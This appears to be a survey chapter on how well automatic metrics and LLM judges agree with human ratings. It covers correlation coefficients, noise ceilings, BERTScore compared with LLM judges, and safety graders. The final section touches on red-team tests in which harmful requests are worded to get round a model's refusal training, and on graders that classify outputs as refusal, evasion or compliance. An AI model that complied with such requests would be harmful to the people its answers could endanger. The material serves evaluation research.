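*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) compared three LLM judges with people on entity alignment, which means deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. Across all the pairs in the human evaluation, the judges' scores had a rho of 0.86 to 0.92 with people's scores. Rho was 0.78 to 0.87 among non-matches, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among true matches. People had given every true match a high score, so there was little variation for the judges to match. The prompts also exposed the correct label, which may have influenced the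 judges' scores, and about 50 pairs in each group are too few to separate the two explanations.

A few outlying systems have the opposite effect. Mathur and colleagues looked for them in the 2019 translation contest with a rule based on the median, which extreme values barely affect. For a system with human score s:

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s - median(s)|)

z = (s - median(s)) / MAD

They treated a system as an outlier if its z was above 2.5 or below -2.5. The table gives Pearson's r before and after they removed the outliers. YiSi-1 compares a translation with a reference using contextual vectors, much as BERTScore does, while YiSi-2 compares the translation with the original sentence.

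| Translation direction (systems before and after) | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (22, 20) | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German (22, 20) | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–German (22, 20) | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | -0.01 |
| English–Kazakh (11, 9) | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Kazakh (11, 9) | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Gujarati–English (11, 10) | YiSi-2 | -0.57 | 0.82 |

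Across all 22 English–German systems, YiSi-2 had a high correlation (r = 0.92), but that figure depended entirely on two systems. Including every system also hides most of BLEU's disadvantage against YiSi-1. In the Gujarati example, YiSi-2 scored a bad system too highly, so removing that system made the metric look better than it was. Careful researchers would report the correlation both with and without such systems.

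These effects matter more as systems improve and their scores move closer together. Four systems of similar quality seem to be too few for a reliable correlation, whether the systems are good or bad. The organisers of the 2019 contest found that for seven of 18 language pairs, correlations fell towards zero or below as they narrowed the comparison to the best four systems, which suggested that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues then calculated r for every run of four neighbouring systems, from the worst to the best, and the results were erratic, with no consistent trend by quality.

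### The noise ceiling

A correlation also depends on how consistent the human ratings are. Reliability is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between outputs, with the rest coming from the raters' inconsistency. Suppose a perfect scorer returned each output's true quality. Its correlation with the human ratings would be the standard deviation of true quality divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which gives the noise ceiling:

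highest expected r = √reliability

If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect scorer is expected to correlate with them at only about 0.77. An r of 0.70 would be close to that maximum, but mediocre in a study whose raters agreed almost completely.

More raters raise the ceiling. If one rater has a reliability of q, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

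reliability of the average = k × q / [1 + (k - 1) × q]

In the study of interpretive answers, accuracy ratings had a reliability of 0.545 for a single rater and 0.782 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. Averaging three raters therefore raises the noise ceiling for single answers from 0.74 to 0.88. A scorer that correlated at 0.8 with true quality should correlate with the ratings at 0.59 in a study with one rater per answer and at 0.71 in a study with three.

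Range restriction also lowers the highest correlation a scorer can be expected to reach. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the standard deviation of true quality halves while the raters stay equally inconsistent, reliability drops to 0.27. A perfect scorer's expected r then falls from 0.77 to 0.52.

Some researchers correct for unreliable ratings by dividing r by its ceiling, the square root of the ratings' reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) does this for a model that predicts how safe a street looks. With a reliability of 0.6, an observed r of 0.50 becomes 0.65. The corrected figure estimates how well the scorer would match perfectly reliable ratings. It assumes that the raters' errors are random, and it will be too high if reliability is underestimated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that variation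 among human labels need not be noise. If readers really differ about what is funny or offensive, averaging their ratings discards information.

Researchers also compare a scorer with a typical human rater. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) sets aside one rater at a time, correlates that person's ratings with the consensus of the others, and averages the correlations. A scorer can beat this benchmark without being perfect, because individual raters are inconsistent too.

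When a human rater is compared with a consensus, the consensus has to exclude that rater's own scores, or the correlation will be too high. Gao, Ruan and colleagues correlated each SummEval expert with the average of all three experts, including the expert being tested. On that test, three people rating at random would each have an expected correlation of about 0.58. The experts' correlations of 0.71 to 0.84 are therefore inflated, and they exaggerate the gap between the experts and ChatGPT, which had a within-prompt rho of 0.435 for consistency.

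Noisy ratings don't explain every low correlation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967, so any large gap between a judge and these raters is very unlikely to come from the raters' inconsistency. Noise also matters less at the system level, where averaging cancels much of it. On SummEval, Wei and Jia estimate that a perfect scorer would disagree with the human choice between two systems only 4.5% of the time. BERTScore disagrees 33% of the time, which noise alone can't explain.

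### When raters disagree about particular outputs

An overall coefficient covers both outputs that people agree on and outputs that they disagree on. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped outputs by the share of human labels that matched the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the median. Within each group, they compared the agreement among people with the agreement between people and an LLM judge.

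In MNLI, one of their datasets, each item is labelled by whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each item. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The last column compares the most common human label with the judge's most common label over 20 runs.

| Human labels matching the majority | Share of items | Among people | Judge and human majority |
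|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Elangovan and colleagues call the judge's apparent equality with people in the overall figures an illusion, because the judge does better than people only on items that people label differently. When two people give different labels, their agreement on that item is zero, so a random label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. In the paper's simulations, even random labels appeared to match human performance when enough items were uncertain.

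Their comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge. Alpha among people is 1.00 in the second row only because that row contains the items on which all five people agreed, and a sixth person would presumably have disagreed with some of those labels. The judge's raw disagreement rate is more informative. Its label differed from the unanimous human label on 11% of these items in MNLI and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. If people are unanimous that an output is dangerous, a judge that disagrees is probably wrong, and an overall coefficient can hide such errors.

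The results for numerical ratings were less regular. In SummEval, G-Eval's rho with the median human rating of relevance was 0.69 on summaries where the three experts agreed completely and 0.40 where they agreed least. For coherence, the figures were 0.61 and 0.56. The result also depended on how the researchers summarised the judge's 20 runs. Where the experts agreed completely on relevance, Claude's rho was 0.49 using the median of its runs and 0.60 using their mean.

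Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results by level of human agreement, using several kinds of coefficient, and plotting the ratings. One of their plots shows that Mistral Large, used as a judge, almost never gave a 5 for coherence, although the experts' median rating was 5 for over 24% of summaries. This mismatch can't be seen from the judge's rho of 0.56.

Later work also finds that disagreement is concentrated in particular texts, but its conclusion is more favourable to the models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) set aside one of three human coders at a time and compared 13 LLMs with that person. In the studies with more reliable coding, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another far more on the texts that divided people. The researchers infer that much of the disagreement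 between models and people comes from ambiguous texts or instructions.

When people often disagree with each other, a similar level of agreement between a judge and a person is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a model had held its position or given in to a challenge. On 30 items, Cohen's kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and a person. The researchers attribute most of the error to borderline cases, which is consistent with most disagreements being between neighbouring labels. But a mediocre judge could produce similar figures, and 30 items are too few to examine the clear cases separately.

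### Which correlation gives the most stable results

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, the 2024 study of 32 metrics and 30 sets of ratings, also compared the levels. Gao, Hu and colleagues combined r, rho and tau with the three levels above and a fourth, within-system correlation. For this fourth level, they calculated the correlation across prompts for each system's outputs, then averaged the results over systems.

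For each of the 12 combinations, they ran a permutation test on every pair of metrics and averaged the p-values. A lower average means the combination separates metrics more clearly. They also ran their split-half test on each combination to measure how stable the ranking of metrics is. The table gives the results for r, rho and tau, in that order.

| Level | Average p-value (lower is better) | Agreement between halves (higher is better) |
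|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 / 0.118 / 0.125 | 0.774 / 0.770 / 0.753 |
| Within-prompt | 0.128 / 0.150 / 0.149 | 0.768 / 0.738 / 0.739 |
| Within-system | 0.168 / 0.180 / 0.192 | 0.653 / 0.643 / 0.618 |
| System-level | 0.136 / 0.339 / 0.381 | 0.698 / 0.485 / 0.486 |

Gao, Hu and colleagues conclude that pooled Pearson's r is the best measure overall. System-level rank correlations did worst, probably because many of the datasets contain only five or six systems. With five systems and no ties, tau can take only 11 values, so it can't separate 32 metrics well. System-level Pearson's r did much better.

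Pooled Pearson's r is a sensible default for comparing metrics on one dataset, but these tests measure stability, and a stable measure can still be wrong for the purpose. In the invented example with an easy and a hard question, adding more questions of the same kind would make the pooled correlation more precise, but it would still be misleading. Gao, Hu and colleagues accept that the right measure depends on the purpose. A developer choosing between models should therefore still look at system-level results, preferably with more than five systems.

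The study also found that an LLM judge's correlations with human ratings increased as the number of runs averaged rose from one to ten, except for system-level correlations and those based on tau, which hardly changed. Two studies of the same judge can therefore report different pooled correlations because one averaged more runs.

### Comparing two published coefficients

The r of 0.99 for BERTScore in Zhang and colleagues' paper is a correlation across whole translation systems, while the rho of 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4 in another paper is a correlation across summaries of the same article, so the two figures don't show which scorer is better. On those summaries, G-Eval tracked the human ratings much better than BERTScore did.

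The safest comparison is between two scorers tested in one study, on the same outputs and against the same human ratings, with the same coefficient at the same level. If the figures come from different studies, the reader first needs to know which coefficient each study used and at what level. Gao, Hu and colleagues note that some papers don't clearly state the level, and without it the figures can't be compared.

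The next things to check are the number of systems and outputs, how widely the human ratings varied, and whether a few very bad systems or outputs produced most of the correlation. The number of raters per output and their reliability also matter, since a scorer with an r of 0.60 against one careless rater may be better than a scorer with 0.70 against the average of five careful ones. For an LLM judge, the prompt and the number of runs can change the coefficient, as can the base rate (the true share of outputs with the property being graded) for yes/no labels. If a paper omits most of these details, its coefficient is evidence about that one test and a poor basis for ranking the scorer against others.

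## Direct comparisons of BERTScore and LLM judges against human ratings

In most studies since 2023 that tested BERTScore and an LLM judge on the same outputs, the judge tracked human ratings more closely. But its lead ranged from very large to almost none, and on one dataset BERTScore did better.

### News summaries and stories

*Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earliest comparisons, run in February and March of that year. The researchers typed their prompts into the ChatGPT website at default settings, so others would struggle to reproduce the results. One prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100 and another for one to five stars. Both named and defined the aspect to be judged, and each had versions with and without a reference.

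The table gives the within-prompt correlations with SummEval's human ratings, using the 0-to-100 prompt without a reference.

| Aspect | BERTScore: rho / r | ChatGPT: rho / r |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.283 / 0.310 | 0.451 / 0.456 |
| Relevance | 0.311 / 0.346 | 0.439 / 0.473 |
| Consistency | 0.110 / 0.152 | 0.432 / 0.512 |
| Fluency | 0.192 / 0.209 | 0.380 / 0.443 |
| Average | 0.224 / 0.254 | 0.425 / 0.471 |

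The gap between ChatGPT and BERTScore is widest for consistency. Raters judge consistency against the article, which was included in ChatGPT's input, while BERTScore compares a summary only with the reference summary. The gap is narrowest for relevance. A reference shows what one writer thought was important, so similarity to it is some evidence that a summary covers the right content.

Results from BARTScore, an older metric, suggest that access to the article explains much of ChatGPT's lead over BERTScore. BARTScore measures how probable a text is according to BART, a much smaller language model, and can base that probability on the article instead of the reference. A version trained further on news summaries had an average rho of 0.385 on SummEval, about four-fifths of the way from BERTScore's average to ChatGPT's.

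On the NewsRoom dataset, which has seven summaries for each of 60 articles, the plain version of BARTScore had an average within-prompt rho of 0.650, compared with 0.504 for ChatGPT and 0.152 for BERTScore. BARTScore probably used the articles to score the summaries. If so, a scorer can do well on these summaries without following any written criteria.

The gap between BERTScore and the LLM judge was even larger for stories than for SummEval's summaries. In a dataset called OpenMEVA, people rated the overall quality of five model-written stories for each opening. BERTScore had a within-prompt rho of 0.140 with these ratings, and ChatGPT had 0.507. BERTScore compares a story with a reference, but a good story may look nothing like it. Even perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model and uses no reference, reached 0.324.

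Showing ChatGPT the reference story did little to improve its agreement with human ratings and sometimes reduced it. With the 0-to-100 prompt, its rho fell from 0.507 to 0.411. With the star prompt, the within-prompt correlation hardly changed (from 0.472 to 0.478), but the pooled correlation fell from 0.415 to 0.346. ChatGPT may have marked stories down for departing from the reference plot, although Wang and colleagues do not test this.

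### When the human ratings depend on the reference

On RealSumm, a set of news summaries written by 25 systems, ChatGPT's scores tracked human ratings less closely than the other metrics did, the reverse of the usual result. ROUGE-1 had a within-prompt rho of 0.498, while ChatGPT had only 0.195 with the star prompt and a reference. When all the summaries were pooled, ChatGPT's four prompts had rhos between 0.170 and 0.276, while the nine other metrics, including BERTScore, had rhos between 0.427 and 0.533.

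The difference comes from how people rated the summaries. RealSumm uses the pyramid method, in which raters list the separate facts in the reference and count how many each summary mentions. These ratings therefore measure overlap with the reference.

Suppose the reference contains five facts: there was a fire, it was in a warehouse, the warehouse was in Leeds, it happened on Tuesday, and nobody was hurt. One summary includes all five but adds a false claim of arson. Another includes only three but correctly reports that 200 people lost their jobs, which the reference leaves out. The pyramid method gives the first summary 5 out of 5 and the second 3 out of 5, and ROUGE and BERTScore would probably also score the first higher. But a rater judging consistency would mark down the first summary, and a rater judging relevance might prefer the second.

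Wang and colleagues describe RealSumm as having a "lexical bias". That seems slightly unfair, because counting facts is a sensible way to measure coverage, for example when a hospital needs every discharge summary to mention the same five things. They also asked ChatGPT for one overall score, not a count of facts, so its low correlation may mostly reflect a mismatch between the prompt and the raters' task. ChatGPT might have done much better if they had asked it to check each fact in turn.

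BAGEL, a collection of short texts generated from structured data, falls between the two extremes. BERTScore's pooled rho with human ratings averaged 0.261 over three aspects, and ChatGPT's averaged 0.274 or 0.278, depending on the prompt. One of these aspects, informativeness, is whether the output contains all the information in the reference, so a close match to the reference is direct evidence of a good rating.

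The other two aspects, naturalness and quality, do not mention the reference, but the gap was small there too. For naturalness, BERTScore had a rho of 0.288 and ChatGPT had between 0.243 and 0.316. This is likely because the data leave little choice about what to write, so good texts resemble one another.

### Summaries with newer judges

*HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) repeated the SummEval comparison with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B as judges, using 640 summaries of 40 articles and the average of three experts' ratings. In the table, "direct" means the judge reasoned about the summary and then scored it. "Learned rubric" is the method Li and colleagues propose. All figures are within-prompt Spearman's rho.

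| Scorer | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini, learned rubric | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, learned rubric | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

For coherence, both judges' scores correlated with human ratings about twice as strongly as BERTScore's did. For fluency, the correlation for GPT-4o-mini's direct scores was barely higher than BERTScore's. Li and colleagues point out that SummEval's fluency ratings cluster heavily at 5, which leaves little variation for a scorer to match.

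The learned rubric starts from 30 summaries that people have rated. A language model uses these ratings and notes on earlier research to propose more specific criteria for the aspect. The judge then scores new summaries from 1 to 5 on each of the five criteria that best predicted the 30 ratings, and a program averages the scores. This raised GPT-4o-mini's rho for fluency from 0.22 to 0.40. Part of the judge's earlier shortfall therefore came from a lack of information about what these raters meant by fluency, and BERTScore has no way to use such information.

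BERTScore's correlation with human ratings can differ a lot between studies of the same dataset. For relevance on NewsRoom, Wang and colleagues reported a within-prompt rho of 0.162, while Li and colleagues reported 0.28 on 210 of the summaries. The two studies may have used different encoders, and each correlation was calculated from only seven summaries of one article, then averaged across articles. On the same 210 summaries, GPT-4o-mini's direct scores had a rho of 0.46, well above both BERTScore figures.

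### Answers to questions

The summarisation systems in SummEval are old, but the pattern also holds for answers written by LLMs in the statistics study by Nagarkar and colleagues, where all three judges were far ahead of BERTScore on 250 answers from five models. BERTScore had a tau of 0.02 with the overall human mark, slightly worse than the 0.10 for BLEU, which measures plain word overlap, though both were close to useless.

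The comparison may understate the LLM judges' lead over BERTScore. Nagarkar and colleagues broke ties at random by adding tiny amounts of noise. This probably lowered the judges' results much more than BERTScore's, because judges that score in half points produce far more ties.

BERTScore did somewhat better when it compared answers by the same model. Its tau with the overall mark was 0.25 for the basic version of Llama, 0.20 for DeepSeek and close to zero for the other three models, averaging about 0.10 across all five. The judge based on Mistral averaged 0.48, almost exactly its tau on the full set. BERTScore may have improved because comparing answers by one model removes some of the differences in style and typical length between models, which affect BERTScore but have little to do with the quality of the statistics.

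In a smaller study in Portuguese, the LLM judge had a clear advantage on only one aspect. Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, had four models answer 50 questions about the ocean, the Brazilian coast and climate change. Three native speakers rated each of the 200 answers from 1 to 5. The judge was GPT-4o, which received the question and a supporting text but not the reference answer. The table gives Spearman's rho between each automatic score and the average human rating.

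| Aspect | BERTScore F1 | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Completeness | -0.06 | 0.38 |
| Relevance | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Clarity | -0.02 | undefined |

The difference of 0.12 for correctness is probably too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers. Most of the answers were good, so there was little difference in quality for either scorer to detect. For correctness, each model averaged at least 4.46 from people and at least 4.94 from GPT-4o. For clarity, GPT-4o gave every answer a 5. The raters also disagreed a lot. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.13 to 0.50, even though Junqueira and Moreira used a version that counts near misses as partial agreement.

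Completeness varied more. The prompt asked for one short sentence, but Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, often wrote longer answers. Human raters gave Sabiá-3 the highest average for completeness (4.70) and GPT-4o the lowest (3.95). The LLM judge ranked all four models in the same order as the human raters. BERTScore ranked GPT-4o first and Sabiá-3 last, presumably because the short references didn't contain the extra detail. Raters who cared more about the length instruction might have reversed the result.

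One of Junqueira and Moreira's examples favours BERTScore, although they present it as a failure of both scorers. The question was where the first well to receive a certain all-electric system is located. The correct answer was Mossoró, in north-eastern Brazil, but a model replied that the location was not given in the text. People gave the reply low marks, but the LLM judge gave it full marks on every aspect.

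The answer's BERTScore was about 0.59, which was unusually low because the four models' average BERTScores were between 0.78 and 0.81, although Junqueira and Moreira call it comparatively high. A user who sent the lowest-scoring answers to a human reviewer would probably have caught this mistake with BERTScore but missed it with the LLM judge.

### German law exams

The most recent comparison, *BenGER*, contains the strongest evidence for scoring by similarity to a reference. Its validation set has 45 solutions to 15 German law cases. Each case has one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by an LLM. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing who had written it. The LLM judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a current model, which received the case, a reference solution and the reviewers' rubric.

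Across all 45 solutions, the judge's scores correlated only slightly better with the reviewers' average marks (Pearson's r = 0.76) than BLEU did (0.70). The correlation was 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also considers word order.

Only the 15 LLM-written solutions have BERTScores, so those provide the fairest comparison.

| Scorer | Pearson's r on the 15 LLM-written solutions |
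|---|---|
| MoverScore | 0.85 |
| METEOR | 0.78 |
| BLEU | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 |
| Sentence embeddings | -0.01 |

Sentence embeddings had an r of 0.32 on a slightly larger group of 22 solutions, perhaps because a single vector for a whole text is too coarse to separate two long answers to the same case. MoverScore, like BERTScore, compares contextual vectors for individual tokens, but it matches the two texts as a whole instead of giving each token its best match separately. Its high r suggests that contextual vectors can work well for German legal writing, at least on this small sample.

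Fifteen solutions are too few to rank these scorers. Fisher's 95% intervals for the correlations run from 0.19 to 0.87 for the judge and from 0.11 to 0.85 for BERTScore, so the 0.05 difference between the two correlations means very little. The LLM-written solutions may also have been harder for the judge to score than the human-written ones, on which its r was 0.76.

Overlap might work in this case because German law students learn to write solutions in a fixed pattern, in which they name the legal rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and state the result. A good solution will cite much the same statutes and definitions as the reference, often in the same words. The reviewers also marked with a rubric based on the reference solution. The law and the required style leave students little choice in what they write, much as the data does for the writers of BAGEL's short texts.

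*BenGER* also checks whether the judge favours text that resembles the reference. For each solution, the researchers subtracted the human mark from the judge's score, then correlated the difference with BLEU. The correlation was -0.54, which suggests that the judge rewarded overlap less than the reviewers did. But a judge that used a narrower range of marks than the reviewers could produce the same correlation, because it would score the worst solutions too high and the best ones, which tended to have the most overlap, too low.

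BERTScore was better at ranking whole systems. On 581 published exam cases, its ranking of 12 systems correlated with the judge's ranking at a Spearman's rho of 0.97. Nobody marked all those solutions by hand, so this figure measures agreement with the judge, not with people. The systems' average marks also ranged widely, from 36 to 62 out of 100, which made the systems easier to rank.

### Is the encoder to blame?

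BERTScore might track human judgement poorly because encoders such as BERT do not capture the differences that matter to readers, or because its matching and averaging lose those differences. Researchers can test which explanation is right by training an encoder to predict human judgement directly and seeing whether it does better than BERTScore.

Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, compared automatic scores with human ratings on French-language insurance contracts. They had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages, and five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification preserved the legal meaning. Changing one word can alter that meaning. In Quebec law, for example, replacing "vehicle" with "automobile" would exclude bicycles.

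The JUDGEBERT metric is a French relative of BERT with 112 million parameters, which is very small for an LLM judge. It takes the original and the simplification together as input and predicts the students' average rating. Beauchemin and colleagues trained it on about 180 of the pairs and tested it on about 90 others, repeating this with ten random splits. Its average Pearson's r was 0.74. BERTScore, which compared the simplification with the original passage, came second of the eight metrics with 0.46. The study did not include an LLM judge.

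BERTScore's second place is respectable for a metric with no training on the task, especially since it used an English encoder on French text. But its scores were far from the human ratings even after Beauchemin and colleagues put them on the same ten-point scale. They were higher than the ratings for 82% of the pairs, and their root-mean-square error was 3.6 points, the largest of any metric.

When Beauchemin and colleagues added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.94, but its typical error also grew, from 3.6 to 5.1 points. The new pairs were easy to tell apart and widened the range of the ratings, so the higher correlation alone would give a misleading impression of BERTScore's accuracy.

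There are also reasons to be cautious about JUDGEBERT's 0.74. Krippendorff's alpha among the five students was only 0.10. If all of that disagreement were random, the noise ceiling for their average rating would be about 0.60, which is below JUDGEBERT's result. Part of the explanation may be that two of the students marked much more strictly than the others, since a constant difference in strictness lowers alpha without making the average less reliable. Unlike BERTScore, JUDGEBERT did not give full marks to identical sentences until its training included such pairs.

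JUDGEBERT differs from BERTScore in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. JUDGEBERT has a French encoder, processes the two texts together and was trained on ratings of the same kind of document. The result for MeaningBERT helps a little to separate these effects. MeaningBERT is also a trained encoder, but it was trained to predict whether simplifications preserve ordinary meaning in English, and its r was only 0.17. Training is evidently not enough if the language and the kind of judgement differ from those being tested.

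*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests the idea on a more common task, deciding whether an answer is correct. It trains an encoder on synthetically labelled sets of a question, a candidate answer and a reference. The encoder consistently did better than methods that look for matching words, and it matched the performance of much larger LLM judges with less compute. Using synthetic labels also avoids a common objection to trained metrics, that they need a large collection of human ratings.

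However, judging correctness against a reference is relatively easy for a small model, as the LongJudgeBench results for worked solutions suggest. A small encoder that matches a large judge on this task may still do much worse than the judge at assessing a story or a sensitive conversation.

Training helps larger language models too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on rated summaries from SummEval. With 30 ratings for an aspect, the model's within-prompt rho was 0.47 for coherence and 0.31 for fluency. With 200 ratings, these rose to 0.57 and 0.46, at least as good as GPT-4o-mini's direct scores. However, developers need new ratings for each aspect, and the trained model may do worse on other kinds of text.

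Overall, the evidence suggests that BERTScore's main problem is its untrained similarity measure, more than its encoder. An encoder's vectors seem to contain enough information to support much better judgements, but BERTScore isn't trained to recognise which mismatches matter to people. Its lack of access to the question or source document also matters. None of these studies fully separates the effect of training from the effect of the extra input. Separating them would require testing one encoder on the same texts with and without training, and with and without the question.

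### When the gap is large, small or reversed

The next table brings together the main comparisons. The two figures in a row are comparable, but figures in different rows may not be.

| Study | Task and number of outputs | Judge | Coefficient | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Summaries, consistency (1,600) | ChatGPT, 2023 | Within-prompt rho | 0.11 | 0.43 |
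| Wang and colleagues | Stories, five per opening | ChatGPT, 2023 | Within-prompt rho | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Wang and colleagues | Short texts from data | ChatGPT, 2023 | Pooled rho | 0.26 | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Wang and colleagues | Summaries rated by facts shared with the reference | ChatGPT, 2023 | Pooled rho | At least 0.43 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | Summaries, coherence (640) | GPT-4o-mini | Within-prompt rho | 0.26 | 0.50 |
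| Li and colleagues | Summaries, fluency (640) | GPT-4o-mini | Within-prompt rho | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Nagarkar and colleagues | Statistics answers (250) | Fine-tuned Llama | Pooled tau | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Junqueira and Moreira | Portuguese answers, completeness (200) | GPT-4o | Pooled rho | -0.06 | 0.38 |
| *BenGER* | Law exam solutions (15) | GPT-5.4-mini | Pooled r | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The judge's lead over BERTScore is large when good outputs can differ widely from the reference, as with stories, or when the rating depends on something BERTScore does not receive, such as the article behind a summary. It is also large for the statistics answers, where both scorers had the reference but a small error in the working could make the answer wrong.

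A small gap between BERTScore and an LLM judge can have two different causes. On the law exams, both tracked the reviewers moderately well because good solutions resemble one another. On SummEval's fluency ratings, both did poorly because most of the summaries received similar marks. A developer might reasonably use BERTScore as a cheap first check in the first case, but neither score is a good basis for choosing between outputs in the second.

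The reversal on RealSumm depends on how people made the ratings, and the same could happen with any dataset in which raters compare outputs with a reference. A better prompt for the judge might close that gap. The newest judge in the table has one of the smallest leads, so a stronger model does not guarantee a large advantage over BERTScore. The type of task and the raters' instructions seem to matter at least as much as the strength of the model.

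## How well LLM judges agree with people on whether an output is safe

A safety grader is an LLM judge or trained classifier that decides whether an output is harmful, compliant or a refusal. Developers use safety graders to score tests in which a model receives harmful requests, often worded to get round its training to refuse. A safety grader usually has to pick one of a few labels, and a wrong label can lead developers to miss a dangerous answer, whereas an error of half a point in a coherence score rarely matters much.

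### What a safety grader decides

Many outputs are neither plain refusals nor full compliance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well graders agree with people, human labellers rated outputs on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Refused openly and explained why |
| 2 | Appeared to engage, but changed the subject or withheld what the user wanted |
| 3 | Gave some relevant information, with major caveats or gaps |
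| 4 | Largely complied, with doubts or disclaimers |
| 5 | Complied fully |

Levels 3 to 5 count as harmful, so the yes/no label depends on the boundary between evasion and partial compliance, which is probably the hardest to draw.

Some outputs don't fit any label well. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, describes replies that explain how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. The user gets nothing harmful, but the model hasn't refused. Bin Safi decided to count such replies as evasive, which alone raised the share of outputs that one grader treated as something other than a refusal from 42.3% to 51.2%.

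Similarity to a reference is a poor way to judge whether an output is safe, because there is seldom one right response. A good refusal may be a single sentence, an offer of safer help or a helpline number, and harmful answers vary even more. BERTScore is also calculated without the request, though the same paragraph about medicine doses could be sensible for a nurse and dangerous for somebody who has just mentioned suicide.

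A refusal and a compliant answer can also share most of their words. Suppose the reference is "I can't tell you how to open your neighbour's lock without a key". An answer that begins "I can tell you how to open your neighbour's lock without a key" and then gives instructions would have high recall, since nearly every token in the reference has an exact match. The instructions would lower its precision, but so would a long paragraph of harmless advice. "Please call a locksmith" is safe but would probably score lower than either.

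An LLM judge receives the request and a definition of harm, so it can at least attempt the right task.

### Measures for yes/no labels

In this invented example, a grader and a group of people label 1,000 outputs.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 80 | 90 |
| Grader: harmless | 20 | 810 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the grader calls harmful, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful outputs that it calls harmless. Precision is the share of the grader's "harmful" labels that are right.

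false-positive rate = 90 / (90 + 810) = 10%

false-negative rate = 20 / (20 + 80) = 20%

precision = 80 / (80 + 90) = 47%

The grader agrees with people on 89% of the outputs. This sounds good, but a grader that called everything harmless would agree on 90% and miss every harmful output. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

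kappa = (pₒ - pₑ) / (1 - pₑ)

The grader labels 17% of the outputs harmful and people label 10% harmful, so pₑ is 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.764. Kappa is therefore (0.89 - 0.764) / (1 - 0.764) = 0.53. Kappa is 0 for the grader that labels everything harmless.

Kappa and precision both depend on the base rate of harmful outputs. If half the outputs were harmful and the grader's two error rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 47% to 89% and kappa from 0.53 to 0.70. Two studies can therefore report quite different kappas for graders with the same error rates.

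Researchers can also code yes/no labels as 1 and 0 and calculate Pearson's r, which is 0.56 in the example. Like kappa, r doesn't show whether the grader mostly misses harmful outputs or mostly flags safe ones, which matters a great deal in a safety test.

Some graders return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an output counts as harmful. The area under the ROC curve, which Zhang and colleagues used for paraphrases, summarises a grader's performance across all thresholds. Here it is the chance that a harmful output scores higher than a harmless one, and 0.5 again means guessing. If the area is low, no threshold will make the grader accurate.

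### GPT-4 compared with 112 raters

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), an early and carefully designed comparison, reported a fairly favourable result for LLM judges. It used 350 conversations between crowd workers and LaMDA, an older Google chatbot. Another 112 crowd workers had rated every conversation on five yes/no questions, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and polarisation. If a rater answered yes to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

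GPT-4 analysed each conversation against these criteria, then rated it from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). Its ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the share of people who called the conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median rater's labels.

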